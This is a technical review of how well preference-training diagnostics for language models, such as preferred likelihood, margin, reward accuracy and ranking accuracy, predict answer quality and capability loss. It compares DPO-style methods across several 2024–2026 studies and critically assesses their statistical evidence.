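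Preference training tends to make answers longer, but this does not seem to explain the decline. When Rafailov and colleagues added a length correction to the loss for the 2.8B model, the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate changed, but over-optimisation remained and may have got worse. Shi and colleagues found no significant correlation between preferred likelihood and answer length (−0.114 for the 7B model and 0.198 for the 35B model).

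### Raw gap, reward accuracy and loss

Shi and colleagues found that the raw likelihood gap was no more informative about answer quality than the preferred likelihood. The settings that produced the widest gaps did not produce the best answers. In the DPO and IPO runs, very wide gaps coincided with a falling win probability after about 1,000 updates, roughly halfway through the epoch.

The paper's heatmaps plot preferred likelihood against dispreferred likelihood, with a point for every 50 updates. A checkpoint is on the frontier if no other checkpoint does better on one likelihood without doing worse on the other, where "better" means a higher preferred likelihood or a lower dispreferred one. The best checkpoint was often in the middle of the range rather than on the frontier, where it would have to be if improving either likelihood always improved the writing.

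This refutes the simple rule, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Each map contains many checkpoints, and normally only a few can be on the frontier, so a checkpoint chosen at random would usually miss it too. The learning curves are more persuasive because they show individual runs getting worse while their gaps are wide.

Rafailov and colleagues compared win rate with reward accuracy. They found little or no correlation for DPO and the hinge loss. IPO showed a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models both ranked the pairs better and wrote better summaries. Among models of the same size, they saw no relationship. The correlation across sizes would therefore not help a developer choose between checkpoints of one model.

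Loss was no better a predictor, but this may be partly because the DPO loss depends on β as well as on the model. The trained model in the earlier worked example has a loss of 0.096 with β = 0.1, but the same model has a loss of 0.585 with β = 0.01. Comparing losses across seven values of β therefore mixes different scales. Reward accuracy avoids this problem because changing β never changes which of two implicit rewards is higher, so the result for accuracy is more informative.

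Training loss can be informative for other objectives. Zhang and Ranganath trained Pythia 2.8B with reinforcement learning on objectives that directly reward a higher win rate, in 72 combinations of dataset, objective and regularisation. Better training loss correlated with a better win rate on test prompts (p = 0.00008). Unlike the DPO loss, those objectives average over responses that the model itself writes. For direct alignment algorithms, Zhang and Ranganath recommend choosing checkpoints by win rate.

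### Adding a term that keeps the preferred response likely

Shi and colleagues also changed the preferred likelihood more directly, by adding a retention term to the loss:

total loss = DPO loss − λ log π(y_w|x).

A larger λ puts more pressure on the model to keep the preferred response likely. The first experiment combined four values of λ with three values of β, using the 7B model and UltraFeedback. At some values of β, changing λ had little effect on either the preferred likelihood or the win probability. Where λ did raise the likelihood, the answers were sometimes worse. The experiment was repeated with IPO, and with the 35B model on the private dataset. In the 35B runs, models with similar preferred likelihoods tended to show the same trends in win probability throughout training.

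This sweep is better evidence about likelihood than the scatterplots because it allows comparisons between models with the same β and the same amount of training, whereas checkpoints from a single run differ in how long they have trained. The sweep suggests that the retention term affects quality largely through the likelihood, and that raising the likelihood does not always improve the model. It does not isolate likelihood completely, because the retention term also changes the raw gap and the model's distance from the reference.

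### Diversity and factual recall

To find out why a somewhat lower likelihood might help, Shi and colleagues measured how varied the models' answers were by counting the distinct sequences of one to five tokens across all the answers, with a correction for length. For each loss, the settings with lower preferred-response likelihoods generally produced more varied text. Variety and win probability rose together early in training, but later variety kept rising while win probability fell.

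They suggest that variety helps a model respond to unfamiliar prompts until that variety starts to include words people would not want. They propose falling entropy over the ten most likely next tokens, and a fall in those tokens' total probability, as warning signs that variety has become harmful. This explanation is plausible, but the early rise is weak evidence for it. Nearly everything about a model changes in the first few hundred updates, and changes other than variety might have improved the answers.

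The result was the opposite on factual questions, where models with a higher preferred likelihood scored better. Shi and colleagues tested the UltraFeedback models on 3,610 questions from Natural Questions and 7,993 from TriviaQA, two standard collections with short reference answers. A developer who cared mainly about short factual answers would therefore choose a different checkpoint from one who cared about open-ended requests.

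Some of this difference comes from the scoring. The F1 score combines the share of the model's words that appear in the reference answer with the share of the reference answer's words that the model produced. Asked where Dakar is on the map, a high-likelihood model answered "Senegal" and scored 100 per cent. A model with a middling likelihood wrote two correct sentences that named Senegal, West Africa and the Atlantic coast, but the extra words reduced its score to 8.7 per cent.

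Shi and colleagues checked for this by asking GPT-4o whether each Natural Questions answer was right, wherever the correct words appeared. All the scores rose, but the trend remained similar. So the F1 scores exaggerate how badly the lower-likelihood models did, but the fall in factual accuracy seems to be real, at least for the 7B model on that set of questions. They describe it as a trade-off between memorising facts and adapting to open-ended tasks, but further preference training could equally reduce the model's factual knowledge.

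### How strong the evidence for a hump is

A quadratic has one more adjustable constant than a line, so it always fits the same points at least as well. The improvement is meaningful only if it is larger than an extra constant would bring by chance. Shi and colleagues report correlations with answer length and their p-values, which together imply about 97 points for the 7B model and 49 for the 35B model. With 97 independent points, a useless extra constant would reduce the error by about half a per cent on average.

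The points are not independent, however, because a checkpoint at update 1,000 is the checkpoint at update 500 with further training, and its errors will be similar. But even if each of the 18 combinations of loss and coefficient counts as only one observation, a useless constant would reduce the error by only about 3 per cent, compared with the observed 24 to 26 per cent, so the curvature is very probably real.

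A curved relationship doesn't necessarily have a peak, since it could rise and then level off. Pooling several losses could also make the overall pattern curve if each loss tends to produce its own range of likelihoods. The individual runs are stronger evidence of an actual decline, because both groups saw some runs in which answers got worse as training continued.

Sampling error matters more for the finding that reward accuracy and win rate are unrelated. With 256 prompts, a win rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Two checkpoints whose true win rates differ by 3 points could easily come out in the wrong order, and this noise hides weak relationships. The Pythia results are good evidence against a strong link between reward accuracy and win rate within a model size, but they don't rule out a weak one.

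Both studies used model judges. A judge biased toward a certain style might score the early changes from training higher and the later ones lower, making win rate rise and then fall where human ratings might not. The studies used very different judges on different tasks, so a quirk of one judge is unlikely to explain both results. The judges could still share a bias, and neither study checked the rise and fall against human ratings.

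The two papers measure preferred likelihood differently. Subtracting the reference model's likelihood cannot create or remove a hump in the curve, because it shifts every checkpoint by the same amount when the starting model and the set of responses are fixed. Sums and per-token averages are harder to reconcile because converting between them depends on response length. A fall of 30 in the summed log-likelihood is a fall of 1 per token for a 30-token summary but only 0.1 per token for a 300-token answer. The two papers therefore agree on the shape of the curve, but readers cannot apply the position of the peak in one paper to the other.

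These comparisons don't identify the cause of the decline in win rate. As a run continues, the preferred likelihood falls while the raw gap, the KL divergence and the number of updates all increase. If any one of them causes win rate to rise and then fall, plotting win rate against the others will show a similar pattern.

### A zero correlation does not mean no information

A quantity can fail as a score to maximise and still say a good deal about quality. Suppose five checkpoints had these results:

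| Preferred log-likelihood per token | −1.0 | −1.2 | −1.4 | −1.6 | −1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate (per cent) | 40 | 52 | 56 | 52 | 40 |

The correlation between the two rows is exactly zero, but anyone who knew this curve could determine the win rate exactly from the likelihood. A developer who simply kept the checkpoint with the highest likelihood would end up with one of the two worst models.

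The likelihood results resemble this table with a lot of noise added. They rule out both "higher is better" and "lower is better", but they don't show that preferred likelihood is uninformative. The 35B runs with the retention term suggest that it is informative, since models with similar likelihoods showed similar trends in win probability. To use likelihood in practice, a developer has to know where the peak is, and finding it requires generating answers and judging them. The peak may also move with the model, the loss and the data.

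The negative result is stronger for reward accuracy. Among models of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues could see no relationship of any shape between reward accuracy and win rate.

### Results from newer models

The models in both 2024 papers are now old, and Pythia was weak even then. Two 2026 papers give some idea of whether the findings hold for newer models, but neither repeats the original plots of win rate against preferred likelihood.

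Tang (2026), in *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, trained Qwen3.5-9B to act as a customer-service agent that looks up records and makes bookings. The training data came from the agent's own attempts at the 375 tasks in tau2-bench, a benchmark with simulated customers. Where a successful and a failed attempt at the same task diverged, the successful action became the preferred response and the failed one the dispreferred response. This gave 161 pairs. Tang tried 16 DPO configurations and gives the training figures for three:

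| β | Learning rate | Updates | Preferred reward | Margin | Accuracy | Result on the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 | +0.03 | 2.83 | 0.93 | best of the 16 |
| 0.20 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 150 | −0.28 | 3.93 | 0.91 | banking score collapsed to 0.01 |
| 0.15 | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 150 | −1.16 | 5.05 | 0.94 | severe losses in airline and retail tasks |

The margin nearly doubled from the best run to the worst, while accuracy barely changed. A developer who chose the run with the widest margin or the highest accuracy would have deployed the worst of the three. The margin was still informative, because it rose consistently as quality fell across the three runs.

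The preferred response's implicit reward ranked them correctly, and Tang considers its sign the most useful signal across all 16 configurations. The agent improved in runs where the reward stayed positive. This seems to contradict the Pythia results, in which win rate improved while the preferred likelihood fell, but the two studies had different starting points. Rafailov's group had already fine-tuned its models on the summarisation data, after which the preferred likelihood normally falls. Tang reports no such step, and the preferred actions were selected from the agent's successes, so good training could still make them more likely.

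This experiment also provides only weak evidence. It covers one model, with no repeated training runs or error bars, and the agent was trained on the same tasks used to measure its success. The best run's preferred reward was barely above zero, so zero may not be the right threshold elsewhere. The dataset had 161 pairs and each update used at least eight, so even 100 updates meant about five or more passes through the data, far more than in either 2024 paper.

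Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) tested the validation loss on a much larger scale in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*. They trained five Qwen3 models on about 259,000 pairs, with 70 combinations of learning rate and β in total, and measured the loss on 1,300 held-out pairs. They then tested every model on four chat benchmarks scored by a model judge and seven fixed tests of skills such as mathematics and following instructions. The table shows rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse.

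| Model size | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower loss and better chat scores | −0.19 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.47 |
| Two judges' rankings of the same models | −0.27 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Benchmark scores at 30 per cent of training and at the end | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

Mahadik and colleagues call validation loss an unreliable guide, and its correlation with the combined chat score is only 0.18 when all sizes are pooled. At 0.6B, the two judges disagreed about which models were good, so there was no reliable ranking to predict. The correlation was positive at each of the other four sizes and averaged about 0.38, so validation loss gives some information about chat quality, but not much.

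The loss was not enough to choose a model by. On a scale from 0 for the best configuration to 1 for the worst, the configuration with the lowest loss averaged 0.62 for chat quality, and at 0.6B it was the worst of all. At 4B, the best configuration would beat the worst in an estimated 84.5 per cent of comparisons, and the worst configurations wrote less well than the model did before DPO. The judges agreed at 1.7B and above, so noise from one judge is unlikely to have hidden a strong relationship between loss and quality.

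Mahadik and colleagues also controlled for the loss's dependence on β by comparing only runs with the same β. The correlation between a low loss and a good overall score still ranged from −0.67 to 0.67 across model sizes. Some of those comparisons included only three learning rates, so wide variation is expected, and each configuration had only one training run. The paper's results on newer models support the 2024 finding about loss. They provide only indirect evidence about the margin, through the loss, and the paper does not test the hump in preferred likelihood.

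Early benchmark scores predicted the final ranking of models much better than the loss did. After 30 per cent of training, the ranking across all eleven benchmarks already resembled the final one at every model size, although less closely at 14B. At 4B, the configuration leading at that stage also finished first.

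## Whether models that rank responses correctly also write better ones

The checkpoint comparisons used reward accuracy. Ranking accuracy is a more direct test because it depends only on the model's own probabilities. Chen and colleagues found that good chat models do not do well by this measure, although they should if preference training works by teaching a model which of two answers is better.

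### An audit of released models

Chen and colleagues took 1,000 examples from each of six preference datasets and computed the likelihoods that more than a dozen open models gave to the responses. Four of the models had already been trained on preferences: Zephyr 7B DPO and Tulu 2 7B DPO with DPO, and Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 7B IT with RLHF. Chen and colleagues describe such models as state of the art for the time, yet on most of the datasets these four ranked fewer than 60 per cent of pairs correctly, when guessing would get 50. The clear exception was a synthetic dataset on which even GPT-2 scored 81.5 per cent when likelihoods were averaged per token.

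DPO had barely changed these figures. On Alpaca Farm, a set of instructions with several human votes per pair, Zephyr's per-token ranking accuracy was 54.5 per cent before DPO and 54.3 per cent after. Tulu 2's rose from 53.2 to 53.4 per cent.

With summed log-likelihoods, accuracy was usually below 50 per cent, and only about 23 per cent on held-out Reddit replies from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. These results look worse than they are because raters usually prefer the longer response, and summed likelihoods penalise length.

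The audit did not measure win rates, so any conclusion it supports about quality relies on these models' reputation as good assistants. But it shows that a chat model can be well regarded and still rank preference pairs little better than chance.

### What perfect training would achieve

Low accuracy could be a limit of the objective, since DPO and RLHF both hold the model near a reference model that may have ranked many pairs wrongly. To check, Chen and colleagues worked out what a perfectly trained model would do. Let α be the share of raters who prefer y_w. At the optimum, the model's predicted preference probability equals the raters', so σ(m) = α and the margin m is log(α / (1 − α)). Writing the margin in terms of likelihoods and rearranging gives

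π*(y_w|x) / π*(y_l|x) = [ π_ref(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ] · ( α / (1 − α) )^(1/β).

Training multiplies the reference model's ratio by a factor that depends on how strongly raters agree and on β. Suppose the reference model makes the preferred response a thousand times less likely than the other, and 80 per cent of raters prefer it:

| β | Factor | Optimal ratio | Margin | Is the ranking correct? |
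|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4¹⁰ ≈ 1.05 million | 1,049 | 1.39 | yes |
| 1 | 4 | 0.004 | 1.39 | no |

The ranking flips only if β is below about 0.2. The margin is 1.39 in both rows, so a developer cannot tell from it whether the model ranks the pair correctly.

Applying the formula to every pair in a dataset gives the idealised ranking accuracy. Chen and colleagues calculated it on Alpaca Farm for five values of β from 0.01 to 10, because they did not know which value some developers had used. The idealised columns give the lowest, median and highest results as percentages.

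| Model | Observed, per token | Idealised, per token | Observed, summed | Idealised, summed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 54 | 86 / 98 / 100 | 42 | 90 / 99 / 100 |
| Tulu 2 7B DPO | 53 | 87 / 97 / 100 | 42 | 91 / 99 / 100 |
| Gemma 7B IT | 54 | 73 / 73 / 97 | 40 | 67 / 93 / 100 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 53 | 87 / 97 / 100 | 40 | 91 / 99 / 100 |

The models fall 19 to 59 percentage points short of the median idealised accuracy. Chen and colleagues call this difference the alignment gap.

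The size of this gap is less certain than the table suggests. When all four raters agreed, the calculation treated the preference as about 99.9 per cent certain. Four votes are too few to justify that, because even at α = 0.8 all four raters would choose the preferred response about 41 per cent of the time. With β = 0.1, a perfect model could overcome a reference error of up to 69 units of log-likelihood at 99.9 per cent certainty, but only 14 at α = 0.8.

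The lowest figures for summed likelihoods are also hard to reconcile with the formula. At β = 10, even a unanimous vote only doubles the reference ratio. Zephyr's starting model ranked 41.5 per cent of pairs correctly, so to reach 90 per cent, it would need to have misranked nearly half of all pairs by less than 0.7 in log-likelihood, which is implausible for whole responses. At ordinary values of β, a unanimous vote multiplies the ratio by much more, so a substantial gap probably remains, but 59 points may overstate it.

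### How the margin grows while the ranking stays wrong

When the reference model misranks a pair, let c be how far its log-likelihood for the dispreferred response exceeds that for the preferred one. The margin is positive as soon as training narrows this gap, but the model ranks the pair correctly only when the margin reaches βc. Chen and colleagues state the same condition in terms of the loss, which must fall to −log σ(βc) or lower.

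In the example above, c is 6.9. With β = 0.1, the ranking flips once the loss on the pair falls from 0.693 to 0.406. With β = 1, the loss has to fall to 0.001. IPO has a similar limitation. Its target is 5 at τ = 0.1, so a model that reaches it exactly will still misrank every pair on which the reference model was wrong by more than 5.

To see how often rankings flip in practice, Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, with three random seeds each, and tracked 1,000 of the training pairs. In the Pythia run they describe in detail, fewer than 10 per cent of the initially misranked pairs had flipped by the point of lowest validation loss. The loss kept falling mainly because margins grew on pairs the model already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the model had begun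 to overfit.

Some of the remaining ranking errors would not matter to a user, because a model could write excellent long answers and still give any one of them a lower probability than a very short reply. In one of the hardest pairs for Pythia, a user says they will look up a VPN service on a review site. The preferred reply is a long paragraph about choosing a VPN, and the dispreferred reply is "You're welcome." The reference model assigns the short reply a log-likelihood 457.6 units higher, so at β = 0.1 the margin would have to reach about 46 to flip the ranking. The average loss on this pair at the best checkpoints was 3.05, far above its starting value, so training had on average moved the pair in the wrong direction.

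### Ranking accuracy and win rate during training

Chen and colleagues then compared ranking accuracy directly with the quality of a model's writing. They saved checkpoints of Pythia 2.8B during one epoch of DPO and had each checkpoint answer 500 prompts from the training data. They used GPT-4 as the judge, with the automatic evaluation from AlpacaEval, a public chat benchmark, to compare these answers with the reference model's. They plotted both measures against how far the model's weights had moved from their starting values.

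Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together at first. Once the weights had moved further, ranking accuracy kept rising but win rate fell. Test loss was still falling at that point, so a check for ordinary overfitting would not have caught the drop in win rate.

They repeated the comparison with a modified DPO loss that multiplies the reference model's log-ratio by a constant γ. A γ of 1 gives ordinary DPO, and a γ of 0 removes the reference model, so that any positive score means a correct ranking. They trained models for five epochs with nine values of γ from 0 to 2 and kept the best model for each. The two measures moved in the same direction at γ = 1.25 and above, but not always at lower values, where the reference model had less influence.

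These results suggest that ranking accuracy is useful early in training and misleading later. They may also help explain why Rafailov's group found little correlation between reward accuracy and win rate, since pooling early and late checkpoints could hide a relationship that reverses during training. But the evidence comes from one model and one dataset, and with 500 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. Changing γ also changes how far the model moves, so the second experiment can't separate the effect of ranking accuracy from the effect of distance. Chen and colleagues speculate that the relationship reverses because pushing the margin too far damages writing abilities acquired in pretraining.

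*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), from Google DeepMind, similarly found that models trained on a fixed dataset were better at telling preferred responses from dispreferred ones than models trained on their own fresh responses, but wrote worse answers.

### AMaPO: better ranking and better writing

More recent work reports that the two can improve together. Deng, Feng and Lei (2026), in *AMaPO*, argue that DPO wastes effort on pairs the model already ranks correctly and gives too little to those it ranks wrongly. Their method builds on SimPO, a relative of DPO that drops the reference model, scores responses by per-token log-likelihood and requires the preferred response to lead by a fixed amount. AMaPO instead sets the required lead separately for each pair. If r is a pair's current lead, and μ and s are the mean and standard deviation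 of the leads in the training batch, the method computes

g = max( μ · (μ − r) / s, 0 ).

Pairs with a typical or larger lead normally have g = 0 and no extra requirement. For the others, the required lead is β·e^g, so training pushes hardest on the pairs that are furthest behind.

Deng and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B in two setups. The "Base" setup started from a pretrained model that the researchers had fine-tuned themselves. The "Instruct" setup started from a public chat model and used preference pairs made from that model's own answers. Each table cell gives the ranking accuracy on RM-Bench, a test with subtle differences between responses, followed by the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, both as percentages. α-DPO is another method that adapts the required lead to each pair.

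| Starting model | DPO | SimPO | α-DPO | AMaPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Base | 55.8 / 15.1 | 56.5 / 21.5 | 58.4 / 17.2 | 58.1 / 24.3 |
| Llama 3 8B Base | 54.6 / 18.2 | 56.9 / 22.0 | 58.2 / 21.7 | 58.6 / 26.4 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 53.2 / 26.8 | 54.9 / 32.1 | 55.2 / 34.2 | 55.5 / 34.5 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 53.4 / 40.3 | 55.7 / 44.7 | 55.0 / 46.6 | 56.5 / 46.1 |

Within each row, methods with higher accuracy tend to have higher win rates. DPO has the lowest accuracy and win rate in every row, and AMaPO ranks first or second on both. The relationship is loose, however. On Mistral 7B Base, α-DPO has the highest accuracy but a lower win rate than SimPO.

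Comparing the rows gives the opposite result. For every method and both model families, the Instruct version has lower ranking accuracy than the Base version but a much higher win rate. Llama 3 8B Instruct trained with DPO is less accurate than Llama 3 8B Base trained with AMaPO, yet its win rate is 14 points higher. Ranking accuracy might help a developer choose between methods for one starting model, but it would be a poor way to compare models with different training histories.

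How well accuracy predicts win rate also depends on the test pairs. Deng and colleagues measured the accuracy of DPO, SimPO and AMaPO on UltraFeedback, using four starting models. When both the prompts and the models that wrote the responses were new, ranking the methods by accuracy gave the same order as ranking them by length-corrected win rate for all four starting models. When the prompts and responses were familiar, the two rankings matched for only one. This suggests that accuracy on new data is more informative, although three methods and four related set-ups are a small sample. According to the extended version of the paper, *AMaPO* (2025), the tests with new material also compared the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one, which probably makes those pairs easier.

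Deng and colleagues conclude that better ranking leads to better writing. Their experiments do not isolate that effect, because AMaPO changes how much each pair influences training as well as how accurately the model ranks the pairs. The sweep over β has the same problem. On Llama 3 8B Base, ranking accuracy and win rate both rose until β was about 3 and then fell, but β also changed the likelihood of the preferred responses.

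Deng and colleagues report only writing scores for variants with parts of the method removed, which could otherwise have been a better test. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, removing the rule that sets the extra requirement to zero for well-ranked pairs raised the length-corrected win rate from 46.1 to 48.6 per cent. The score on MT-Bench, another chat benchmark, fell from 7.2 to 6.7. Without this variant's ranking accuracy, we can't tell whether ranking changed along with either score.

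### Preferences over preferences: better ranking without the best writing

Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, provide a clearer case of the two coming apart. Their method, DPO-PoP, adds labels recording which of two preferences is stronger, for example that A beats B by more than C beats D. The model's margin on the weaker pair then becomes the lead required on the stronger pair:

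L = −log σ( m_strong − m_weak ).

Training treats m_weak as a fixed number, kept between 0 and 10, so the model cannot lower the loss by getting the weaker pair wrong.

They tested two ways of choosing which preferences to compare. The iterative version matches every preference with the same number of weaker ones, so weak preferences get as much training as strong ones. The random version compares preferences at random, so strong preferences are on the trained side more often. In the main experiment, they trained Llama 3.2 3B on UltraFeedback, with labels derived from the dataset's scores, and averaged results over six seeds. The table gives percentages, except for RewardBench, where it gives an overall score.

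| Method | Accuracy on test pairs | RewardBench | Win rate against DPO | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.2 | 75.5 | – | 11.7 |
| Fixed lead of 1 | 71.2 | 75.8 | 54.9 | 11.7 |
| Lead set by score difference | 71.9 | 77.5 | 61.3 | 12.4 |
| Loss weighted by score difference | 72.1 | 77.1 | 53.7 | 11.0 |
| DPO-PoP, iterative | 80.0 | 76.7 | 57.8 | 12.3 |
| DPO-PoP, random | 71.1 | 78.9 | 62.4 | 14.2 |

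The accuracy here appears to be reward accuracy, not ranking accuracy. The iterative version is about 8 points more accurate than any baseline, but the random version, which is no more accurate than plain DPO, writes better answers according to both judges. One judge, used for the win rate against DPO, was a reward model trained on UltraFeedback, which might have favoured some methods. The random version also came first under an independent reward model, with 64.3 per cent against 59.3 for the iterative version. The pattern was the same for Llama 3.1 8B, where the iterative version had higher accuracy than the random one (82 per cent against 71) but a lower win rate (56 per cent against 63).

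The likely reason is that accuracy counts every pair equally. The iterative version ranks more near-ties correctly and more clear-cut pairs incorrectly, which raises its accuracy because near-ties are common in the data. But the preference in a near-tie may reflect little more than noise in the scores, while a clear-cut pair usually contains an answer worth avoiding.

RewardBench also tests whether a model ranks pairs correctly, but on data unlike the training set. Across the six methods in the table, its overall score has a rank correlation of 0.83 with win rate, if DPO's win rate against itself counts as 50 per cent, while accuracy on UltraFeedback test pairs has a correlation of −0.14. As in the AMaPO results, ranking accuracy on unfamiliar data seems to predict win rate better. However, RewardBench scores did not predict win rate when Chittepu and colleagues trained on only 5,000 preferences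 and had GPT-4.1 make the comparisons. All five methods scored within 0.8 points of one another on RewardBench, yet the random version beat plain DPO in 62.2 per cent of comparisons.

Two further experiments changed accuracy and win rate within a single method. In one, Chittepu and colleagues varied the number of comparisons per preference in the iterative version, using 7,500 preferences:

| Comparisons per preference | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
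|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (per cent) | 67 | 67 | 65 | 64 | 63 |
| Win rate against DPO (per cent) | 55 | 68 | 77 | 75 | 69 |

Increasing the number of comparisons from one to four raised the win rate by 22 points, while accuracy fell by 2. More comparisons also mean more training updates, so this result doesn't isolate the relationship between accuracy and win rate either.

The other experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of accuracy, because it corrupted only the labels and kept the method and amount of training the same. When Chittepu and colleagues flipped half the labels at random, leaving no information about which preference was stronger, the iterative version's accuracy rose slightly and its win rate fell. They conclude that its high accuracy may come mainly from how often weak preferences appear in training. Corrupting labels can affect more than ranking, so the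 experiment does not measure what accuracy alone contributes to writing, but it shows that training can raise accuracy on familiar data without improving the answers.

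## Experiments that push the margin further and measure capabilities

A model's win rate can fall because the judge rates its new style lower or because the model has lost an ability, and the win rate alone doesn't distinguish these causes. Two 2026 papers instead measured specific abilities, using questions with correct answers. One tracked these abilities as the margin grew within a run, and the other compared runs with different values of β.

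### A margin of 7

In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Ye Yuan (2026) trained the small open model Qwen3.5-4B to work with US company filings. The "alignment tax" is the ability a model loses during preference training. Ye Yuan is an independent researcher, not the Yuan whose group described gradient entanglement.

After supervised fine-tuning, the model trained on 549 preference pairs. In 378 of them, the preferred response is a long analytical answer and the rejected one is a shortened copy without its numbers, dates and section references. In the other 171, the preferred response is a correct call to a software tool and the rejected one is the same call with the wrong tool's name. Training used LoRA, which freezes the model's original weights and trains a small set of added ones, here 0.034 per cent of the total. Yuan ran the training with eight random seeds, each for 180 updates, or about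 2.6 passes through the data.

The loss combined DPO on per-token averages, with β = 0.5, and a retention term with a weight of 0.5. The margin reached about 7 by the end of training. Since β was 0.5, the two responses' log-ratios differed by about 14 per token. Nearly all of the difference came from the dispreferred responses, whose tokens became on average about 1.2 million times less likely (e¹⁴). For a dispreferred response of 100 tokens, the same change would give a margin of about 140 in ordinary DPO with summed log-probabilities and β = 0.1.

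Yuan tested three abilities with 160 questions each. The first, extraction, is writing a short record with a company's ticker symbol, a filing section and a date. The second, JSON calls, is making tool calls in a fixed format. The third, routing, is assigning a question to one of five categories by writing its label.

With too few questions, a real loss can easily fail to reach statistical significance, so Yuan used equivalence tests, which require evidence that any change is small. An ability counted as preserved only if the whole 90 per cent confidence interval for the change lay within 5 percentage points of zero, both across seeds and across questions. At least seven of the eight seeds also had to stay within those limits individually. Yuan set these rules after two pilot runs and before the other six, but the only evidence of this timing is the local commit dates in Yuan's own repository.

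| Task | Before (%) | After (%) | Change (points) | 90% interval across questions | Preserved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 97.50 | 96.95 | −0.55 | −1.80 to +0.86 | yes |
| JSON calls | 98.75 | 95.23 | −3.52 | −5.31 to −1.95 | not shown |
| Routing | 93.75 | 63.59 | −30.16 | −34.92 to −25.47 | no |

The main hypothesis, that all three abilities would survive, was wrong because routing fell by 17 to 45 points on every seed. The loss in JSON calls is small but appears real, with 45 newly wrong answers over the eight seeds. In 35 of these, the tool was right but the ticker was for the wrong company. The six seeds that Yuan had not seen when setting the rules give the same three verdicts on their own.

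### Routing falls early and partly recovers

Accuracy didn't keep falling as the margin grew, as it should have if a wide margin directly caused the damage. The table gives averages over the eight seeds at update 20, at the end of training, and when the margin passed 1, 3 and 5.

| | Start | Update 20 | Margin 1 | Margin 3 | Margin 5 | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0 | 0.75 | 1.09 | 3.12 | 5.13 | 6.73 |
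| Routing accuracy | 0.938 | 0.852 | 0.816 | 0.587 | 0.626 | 0.636 |
| Invalid label | – | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.196 | 0.133 | 0.106 |
| Valid but wrong label | – | 0.148 | 0.177 | 0.217 | 0.241 | 0.258 |
| JSON-call accuracy | 0.988 | 0.919 | 0.939 | 0.891 | 0.930 | 0.952 |

Routing was worst around margin 3, when the model often made up labels such as TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2. These have the right style, all capitals and underscores, but are not among the five options. Routing later recovered partially because the model made up fewer labels, but the model increasingly chose the wrong valid label.

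The margin was a poor guide to performance in this experiment, both within a run and between runs. Between margin 3 and the end of training, the margin more than doubled while both routing and JSON calls improved. A developer who stopped at margin 3 to avoid a wide margin would have got nearly the worst routing accuracy of any checkpoint. Across the eight runs, wider final margins did not go with lower final routing accuracy. The correlation was about +0.39, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few runs.

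Routing had already lost 8.6 points by update 20, when the margin was only 0.75. Training began at the full learning rate, which Yuan suggests may explain part of this early loss.

### A collapse produced by the scoring rule

Extraction also seemed to collapse at margin 3, mostly because the model had started to write "1" for a section that the reference answer calls "Item 1". Average accuracy was 61.6 per cent when Yuan required an exact match with the reference answer, and 98.8 per cent when Yuan's scoring program treated the two forms as the same. The shortened form then became less common, falling from 37 per cent of answers at margin 3 to 9 per cent at the end.

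Yuan noticed this in a pilot run and set the more lenient rule before the confirmatory runs, so the rule was not chosen to rescue a bad final result. The lenient score is the right measure of whether the model can still find the section, but it would mislead a developer whose software accepts only "Item 1", because for that developer the model did stop working for a while. An exact-match benchmark can therefore greatly overstate the damage from preference training or detect a format change that matters, depending on what reads the output.

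### Preferred reward and held-out margin during the collapse

The usual training diagnostics gave no warning about routing. The implicit reward of the preferred responses stayed flat, averaging between −0.07 and +0.05 per token, while that of the dispreferred responses fell to −14.2 (Yuan reports both before multiplying by β). At least 96 per cent of the margin came from making dispreferred responses less likely, which is roughly what a retention term should produce.

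The final preferred reward was slightly positive on all eight seeds. Tang had found a positive preferred reward to be the best sign of a healthy run, but in Yuan's experiment it was positive in every run that lost 17 or more points of routing accuracy. The two results could both hold if the retention term keeps the reward positive regardless of what happens elsewhere in the model. In that case, Tang's signal would not be useful in runs that include such a term.

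Measuring the margin on held-out pairs didn't reveal the model's decline either. The margin was 7.12 on the training pairs and 6.98 on the 98 pairs that Yuan held out, so the model had learned a distinction that generalised to new pairs of the same kind. It had still lost much of its ability to route questions. However, the preferred and rejected responses were easy to tell apart, and the held-out pairs came from the same generating process as the training pairs, so similar margins were to be expected.

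The likelihood of the correct answers on the test tasks was more informative. It fell by 0.15 per token on extraction, 1.04 on JSON calls and 1.47 on routing, and the losses in accuracy ranked the tasks in the same order. The two weren't proportional, though, since routing answers lost 1.4 times as much likelihood as JSON calls but more than eight times as much accuracy. The fixed fields of a JSON call may leave the model fewer ways to make a mistake than a bare label does, but this can't be the whole explanation, because extraction answers also have fixed fields and lost far less likelihood.

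### The same weights at two levels of precision

To save memory, Yuan trained with the base model's weights rounded to four bits each. Yuan then attached the trained LoRA weights to the original 16-bit model and measured the margins again.

| Pairs | Margin at 4 bits | Margin at 16 bits | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers, training | 8.12 | 2.47 | 3.3 |
| Tool calls, training | 4.92 | 4.02 | 1.2 |
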